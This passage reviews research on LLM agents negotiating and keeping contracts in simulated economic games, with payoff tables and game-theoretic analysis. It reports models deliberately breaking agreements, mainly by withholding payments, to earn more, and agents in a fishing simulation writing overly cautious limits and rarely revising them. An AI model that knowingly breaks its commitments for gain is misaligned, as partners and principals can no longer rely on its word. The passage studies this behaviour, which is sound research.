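Breaches by caterers do more damage, because the customer values the missing meals at more than their ingredients cost. These breaches also tend to come earlier. Caterers that broke the contract missed about two of their five deliveries on average, including those they cancelled after the customer had stopped paying.

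### Cheating or bad planning?

For the column on deliberate breaches, Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' recorded reasoning and classified each model's first breach. A breach counts as deliberate if the agent knowingly delivered or paid too little in order to earn more. There was no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer, and a single pass by one model is not a very strong check. Even so, the customers' breaches are hard to explain as mistakes, because paying an agreed sum takes no planning and more than nine in ten of the classified breaches were deliberate.

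This differs from what Shi and colleagues found in one-shot games, where the models' reasoning often showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise. The difference may be due to ContractSim's contract, which stays in the agent's instructions throughout the game and states the amount due each week.

A later experiment with repeated games also found that most breaches were deliberate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan before announcing what they would do. When the models broke their announcements, they had usually planned to. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the breaches were planned. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another, so the rates in ContractSim may not carry over to other kinds of contract either.

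Gemini is an exception as a caterer. About two-thirds of its classified breaches were planning failures, in which it ran out of the ingredients or money it needed to deliver. It also earned $8 less than the conditional complier. A program that works out how much to order would help with the planning failures, but an instruction to be honest wouldn't help much.

Sajja and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. A careful caterer could keep the hardest of their 180 contracts only about half of the time and the easiest about nine times out of ten, but the models did not keep the easier contracts more often. Contingency clauses, which forgive some shortages, made no clear difference either.

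That test may be weaker than it looks. If many of the contracts were as hard to keep as intended, the conditional complier should have failed as a caterer far more often than in 2.8% of games. The main experiments took all their random prices and losses from a single seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, and that seed may have made even the supposedly difficult contracts easy to keep. If so, the deliberate breaches would look no better, but we wouldn't know how the models behave when a contract is hard to keep.

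The description of the deal mattered too. The researchers took the low-value catering game with the most randomness and made two new versions with the same rules. In one, a hotel owner buys cleaning services and all sums are 100 times larger. In the other, an AI start-up buys computing services and all sums are 1,000 times larger. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, averaged over both roles and all types of partner.

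| Model | Catering | Hotel cleaning | AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 63% | 70% |

The paper describes the models' behaviour as mostly consistent across the three settings, but the increase for Claude is large. The sums grew and the subject changed at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

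### Dealing with a cheat

The models were better at limiting their losses when the other side broke a contract than at honoring contracts themselves. When a caterer took the money and never cooked, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol lost roughly the first payment, about as much as the conditional complier. Claude lost $72 instead of $56 because it still made 22% of the payments that fell due after the caterer broke the contract.

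When the customer never paid, Claude lost about $20 on ingredients as the caterer, and Gemini lost about $11. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing because it waited for the first payment, as the conditional complier does, and never started cooking.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most careful with partners that cheated and, as a customer, the most likely to cheat a partner that didn't. This combination is best for its principal in a single deal, but it would be bad if future partners could find out about it.

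### When a breach pays

Sajja and colleagues prove that the prospect of further contracts can make it rational to keep this one. Suppose two players expect an endless series of contracts, each can see whether the other kept the last one, and a single breach ends their cooperation for good. Let *R* be what a player earns from a contract that both keep, *T* the most it can earn by breaking one, and *P* what it earns when neither side cooperates. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next contract relative to the current one, with each later contract counting less by the same factor. Keeping the contract is then worth *R* every time, while breaking it is worth *T* once and *P* from then on. Keeping it is better if

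*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The averages in ContractSim suggest that a customer or caterer would do better to keep the contract if it gave its next deal even a fifth as much weight as the current one, though the agents there had no next deal. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $166 as a customer that usually cheated, compared with $144 for a conditional complier, and a customer without a deal gains nothing. If $166 is about the most a customer can gain by cheating, the threshold for keeping the contract is a weight of 22/166, or about 0.13. For a caterer that takes the first payment from a conditional complier and disappears, the threshold is (56 − 49)/56, which is also about 0.13.

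A selfish agent can also have a reason to keep a one-off contract if its partner can tell what it plans to do. A customer won't hire a caterer it knows plans to disappear. The caterer therefore does best to plan to deliver, provided it can stick to that plan later, when cheating would pay more. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. People can usually only guess at each other's plans, but the researchers point out that one AI agent might be able to simulate another.

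This argument doesn't cover the final payment. On average, the caterer gains $49 from a contract that both sides keep. If the customer holds back $22 at the end, the caterer still gains $27, which is better than no deal, so it would sign even if it expected the breach. It also can't retaliate after the last delivery. A small, late breach is in effect an unagreed discount. A caterer that expects one can ask for more money earlier, but then the customer would lose more if the caterer disappeared.

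### Telling agents to keep their word

The researchers also ran the games with one extra instruction at a time. In one version, they told the agent to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would never be forced to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that if it broke the contract, it might lose future contracts with the same partner. With either of these instructions, the agents were the first to break the contract much less often.

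The second instruction is more interesting because it doesn't require honesty. What it told the agents was also false, since the experiment started a new agent for every game. The agents kept the contract because they thought breaking it might leave them worse off, which is how a selfish player should respond. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes made no significant difference, probably because most breaches were deliberate.

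Keeping the contract usually costs an agent money. In the games with a conditional complier, an honest customer gives up the extra $3 to $22 that the models earned by cheating, and Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol would each give up about $5 as caterers. In a one-off deal, a principal that cares only about money would leave the instruction out, since the agent's partner can't read the prompt and so can't reward the principal for including it.

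This is the main weakness of relying on prompts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes building the agreed limits into the system through which an agent acts, so that neither party has to inspect or trust the other's agent. That would make the promise an enforced contract again, at least for terms that software can check.

### How much depends on the prompt

ContractSim's standard prompt is somewhat unclear about what the agents should do. It instructs them to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes" their own profit or utility. An agent that withholds the last payment serves its own profit or utility but doesn't perform the contract. The prompt contains nothing about courts, reputation or future business, and it includes a statement that there are no refunds. Many companies would still want their purchasing agent to pay its bills, but these agents weren't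 told that.

Removing the instruction to maximize profit might not change much. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a one-off game in which a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for a single buyer. The adapted product is worth $22,000 to that buyer, but the supplier can't sell it to anyone else. Without a contract, buyers offered at most $1,000 when asked about an adapted product, and suppliers who expected such low offers didn't adapt it. Deleting the instruction to maximize profit didn't change the suppliers' decisions.

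So models that act as a company's buyer or seller may bargain selfishly without being told to. But a buyer that makes a low offer doesn't break an agreement, and the experiment doesn't show whether an agent without the instruction would also refuse to pay money it owes.

The agents in ContractSim also hadn't negotiated the contracts they broke. For the second half of the experiment, each new agent received a finished, computer-generated contract and saw no negotiation. An agent that had just spent 20 messages assuring its partner that it would pay might be more likely to do so, or less.

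### Would trading have done better?

ContractSim compares its contracts with no deal and with ideal play, but not with trading, a comparison that Wyse and colleagues make possible in CT-Bench. The joint gain of $193 from a contract that both sides keep is measured against no deal, so some of it might have been available without any contract.

The closest equivalent of trading would be cash on delivery. Each week, the caterer would cook, and the two agents would exchange that week's meals for money on the spot. Neither could disappear with a payment or withhold the last one, and the most either could lose is a week's ingredients. The caterer could also adjust the menu to whatever ingredients had arrived, without a contingency clause.

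But the caterer would have to buy the ingredients before it knew what the customer would pay. Once the meal was cooked, a selfish customer could offer a dollar for it, as the buyers in Yao and colleagues' experiment did for a product worth $22,000. A caterer that expected this wouldn't cook. A contract that fixes the price in advance removes this problem if the customer keeps it, and the customers in ContractSim made most of their payments. So an unenforced contract could work better than cash on delivery, even between agents that usually cheat at the end.

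We can't tell from the existing results whether it would. Two language models never carried out a contract with each other, so we don't know how much of the $193 they would have gained together. They would gain nearly all of it if the customer withheld only the final payment, but would lose a large part if the caterer stopped delivering in the second or third production week. Adding a cash-on-delivery version and letting the models carry out the contracts they had negotiated themselves would settle the question for this game.

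## What a contract cannot specify

Even perfect enforcement helps only with what a contract covers. The agents in ContractSim could have written clauses for bad luck but left them out. No clause can cover things that whoever enforces the contract can't check.

### Two firms and one project

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents develop software together. Each agent can work hard, put in little effort, or contribute nothing and still use the result. A contract can forbid contributing nothing, but the enforcer can't see how hard each agent works. The table applies the payoff formula from the paper's experiments to invented starting figures, with Firm A's points listed first.

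| | B works hard | B slacks | B walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works hard | 16, 16 | 13, 18 | −2, 22 |
| A slacks | 18, 13 | 12, 12 | −6, 22 |
| A walks away | 22, −2 | 22, −6 | 4, 4 |

Without a contract, each firm does best by walking away whatever the other does, so they end up with a total of 8. A contract that forbids walking away leaves the four outcomes in the upper left. Both firms working hard would give a total of 32, but either could then gain 2 points by slacking. If one firm slacks, the other gains 1 point by working hard. So two selfish firms end up with one working hard and the other slacking, for a total of 31. If they can't settle who does the work and each chooses at random, their total averages 28.

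The contract can't mention effort, and Huang and colleagues compare the problem that remains to a prisoner's dilemma. Under their own formula, it is closer to Chicken, and the loss is much smaller. The contract still raises the total from 8 to around 30 out of 32.

### The cooperation gap

The paper's general argument starts from *states*, the different circumstances that may arise. A contract language partitions these states into cells. A contract can depend on which cell has occurred, but it must treat all states within a cell alike. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions gives the highest total in every state it contains.

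Suppose the software project may turn out to need either speed or security, with equal probability, and the enforcer can't tell which. The right choice yields 32 points and the wrong one 20. A contract that always requires security loses 12 points half of the time, or 6 on average. Huang and colleagues call this expected loss the *cooperation gap*. For a mechanism *M*, meaning any contract or other set of rules that the language allows, it is

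Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(*ω*) − *W*ₛ(*M*, *ω*)]

Here *ω* is the state, *W*\* is the highest possible total in that state, and *W*ₛ is the highest total that selfish agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium under *M*. E is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities.

An incontractible cell doesn't always cause a gap. If both firms can see what the project needs and both profit from the right choice, the contract can leave the choice to them. The theorem therefore rests on a stronger assumption, *strict incontractibility*, which means that under every mechanism in the class, there is some chance of a state in which no outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. By the theorem, the gap is then positive for every such mechanism.

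The proof takes a few lines. In the states that the assumption describes, selfish agents fall short of the maximum, and in all other states they can't exceed it, so their average loss is positive. Almost all of the conclusion is already in the assumption. The theorem also guarantees very little about the size of the loss. The guaranteed minimum is the smallest possible loss in any state multiplied by the probability of the least likely state, which is 1 point out of 32 in the software project if hidden effort is the only problem.

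How much the theorem matters depends on how often its assumption holds. The paper proves that it holds in social dilemmas where the enforcer's records look the same whether or not an agent does its part, because any fine or reward then applies in both cases. The assumption also holds if the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain from cheating.

Hidden effort creates a gap in the same way as indistinguishable records, but it doesn't involve an incontractible cell, because hard work by both firms is always best. Economists call the problem of hidden effort *moral hazard*. Hart (2017) notes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that it can arise even under a complete contract, one that provides for everything that could happen. The software example therefore doesn't test the claim that unforeseen circumstances make contracts fail.

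### Ways around the gap

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to complete contracts, or to unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome. If the enforcer could verify effort, a 3-point fine would be enough to deter slacking. If it could verify only the total, it could fine both firms 3 points whenever the total fell below 32. A firm that slacked would then get 15 points instead of 18, less than the 16 it gets by working hard. The fines would have to go to an outsider, because if one firm paid the other, the recipient would be rewarded for a poor result. Haupt and colleagues' theorem, under which contracts always reach the maximum, relies on full observation and unrestricted payment, so the two theorems don't conflict.

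Economists disagree about whether unforeseen circumstances limit contracts at all. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that they don't have to, as long as the parties can estimate the probabilities of their possible future payoffs. The contract can set up a procedure that makes the parties reveal later what a deal costs or is worth to them, so it doesn't have to describe the circumstances in advance.

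Hart illustrates such a procedure with a coal mine that supplies a neighbouring power plant. Neither side can foresee which impurity in the coal will matter. Suppose the plant later needs coal with little ash, and the mine's manager says it costs $60 a ton to supply. If the plant believes the true cost is $40, it can challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and has to decide whether to sell at $50. She would lose money at that price if her cost were really $60, so if she sells, she must have lied, and the plant receives her fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for the false challenge. A manager who foresees this tells the truth from the start.

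Hart knows of no real contract that uses this procedure, and he concludes that people aren't fully rational. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) grants that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. He also notes that contracts usually fall short of the best outcome when nobody can verify an investment and its results depend partly on chance. So such a procedure might settle the choice between speed and security, but hidden effort would often remain a problem.

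Hart's own work suggests another remedy, deciding in advance who controls whatever the contract leaves open. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the coal it needs. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain. In the software project, the contract could let one firm choose between speed and security. Huang and colleagues didn't test a contract of this kind.

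### Games with hidden effort

In the first set of experiments, copies of the same model played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. The prompts presented these as business decisions, such as whether an AI company should enforce costly safeguards. The simple games gave each player two actions. In the larger games, players also chose high or low effort, which gave them four options. The five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast, and they played 27,000 games in total.

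Players had no contract, a natural-language contract that nobody enforced, or a contract that another model turned into an enforced program. They had up to five turns to negotiate. The program could fine players, transfer points between them or replace a forbidden action, but it had no access to information about their effort. One prompt told players to maximize their own payoff, another told them to maximize the group's total, and a neutral prompt gave neither instruction. The table shows how often players reached the highest possible total in the games with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

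| Game and prompt | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, neutral | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, prosocial | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, selfish | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Stag hunt, neutral | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Stag hunt, prosocial | 100% | 99% | 98% |

As the theory predicts, hidden effort made contracts much less effective for selfish agents. With enforced contracts, the gap was about 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. In the simple games it was only 16 points, which could be due to chance.

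These figures exaggerate the lost welfare, because an outcome worth 31 of 32 points counts as a complete failure. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as many points as prosocial agents without a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as many in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, they cooperated 98% of the time and lost points almost entirely through low effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated only 82% of the time, although the program could have forced them to cooperate every time, so part of that loss is due to poorly written contracts. GPT-4o's contracts were especially weak, and its selfish agents reached the best outcome in less than 1% of games.

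The prosocial agents' near-perfect results are less impressive than they look. The prompt listed the payoffs, and the researchers kept only games in which the total was highest when both players worked hard. An agent told to maximize the total only had to find the largest sum.

Under the neutral prompt, which didn't tell agents to be selfish, an unenforced contract raised success from 9% to 89% in the prisoner's dilemma, and enforcement added nothing. Most of these agents worked hard even though the agreements couldn't mention effort. A sample prompt tells agents with a contract to "honor your commitment", which may explain much of the effect. Even so, the agents usually cooperated without being told to care about the group.

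The paper also estimates how much weight each model gives to the players' total score without being told to. It describes an agent as maximizing *u* + *λW*, where *u* is the agent's own score, *W* is the total, and *λ* is that weight. In the software example, slacking adds 2 points to *u* and takes 1 point from *W*, so an agent avoids slacking only if *λ* is at least 2. The payoff formula gives the same threshold in all of the hidden-effort games once both players cooperate. From play in the simple games without contracts, the paper estimates that *λ* is at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and zero for the other three models.

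### Contracts for a shared lake

The other experiment used GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts at its capacity of 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time and the group catches 600 tons. Fishing ends if the stock drops below 5 tons. In a second version, growth varies at random. Each month, the agents can adopt a new rule if three of the five vote for it.

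Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's catch by about 120 tons and made the lake's fish stock last four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by 32 tons with fixed growth and 30 tons with random growth. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tons with fixed growth and made no clear difference with random growth.

Enforced contracts did badly because the agents wrote overly cautious rules and then kept them. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the stock reached 75 tons. When a contract was clearly wasteful, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. The ideal rule was easy to write because growth was fixed, so the limits of contract language did not cause these losses.

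The paper also reports an efficiency of 0.65 for selfish agents with enforced contracts and 0.84 for those without, but the total catch is a better measure. The efficiency formula compares the catch with what the remaining stock could sustain, so a group that emptied the lake in the first month would get a perfect score.

The catch figures don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that contracts work less well when growth is random. Unenforced contracts helped about as much in both versions, and enforced ones did less damage when growth was random. The program had access to the stock level every month, so it could have adjusted the limit to what had grown back. The prosocial agents had no advantage over the contract in predicting growth. Caring about the group closes the gap only if agents know something that the contract can't take into account, which the paper's proof assumes they do.

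A small test with Grok 4.1 Fast suggests that agents are more likely to keep a contract if they believe it will be enforced, whatever its terms. All agents had the same contract, but the researchers told only some of them that it would be enforced. In the one-shot games, agents broke it 4% of the time if they expected enforcement and 27% if they didn't. In the lake, the rates were 51% and 85%. The lake contract allowed each agent only 3 tons a month, less than a third of the sustainable catch, so the agents had good reason to object to it.

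### Agents that care and rules for those that don't

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers have to build agents that care about others' welfare. Such agents do what the contract would have required if its writers could have specified it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each also earns more than it would if all were selfish. Caring about total welfare never gives an agent a reason to abandon an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents could sustain.

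But a caring agent needs a partner that cares too. Tewolde and colleagues prefer mechanisms that work for selfish agents, because prosocial prompts and training depend on users and developers choosing them. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can ruin a prosocial group. In the software project, a firm that always works hard gets −2 points if its partner walks away, but is guaranteed at least 13 under a contract that forbids walking away. So even an incomplete contract can make caring much less risky.

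Competition may also favour selfish agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation held up better in two of the games.

Principals may also object to an agent that maximizes the total, because it would give up $100 of their money whenever someone else gained $101. The experiments avoided this conflict because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the outcome with the highest total was also fair and benefited everybody.

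Prosocial agents would have to recognize each other to avoid exploitation. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code. Past cooperation is weaker evidence, because an agent may cooperate only for its own benefit. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes experiments in which self-interest and concern for others lead to different behaviour. A one-off game with hidden effort could separate the two motives, since a selfish agent has no reason to work hard if nobody will ever know.

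Mechanisms for selfish agents don't always work either. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 self-interested DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter, but it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated. The table shows the honest agents' average gains.

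| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Optional mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |

The mediator did best because it guaranteed the exchange whenever both sides used it. Contracts did worse overall than trading without formal protection. They took several steps to arrange, and agents rejected or ignored many proposals. The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717, and agents still broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

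The researchers ran each version only once, with one model, so small differences mean little. But the pattern is similar to CT-Bench's, where contracts helped most with unreliable partners. Agents with contracts gained 15% less than those who just traded when everyone was honest, but the two groups did about equally well when almost half the market was made up of cheats.
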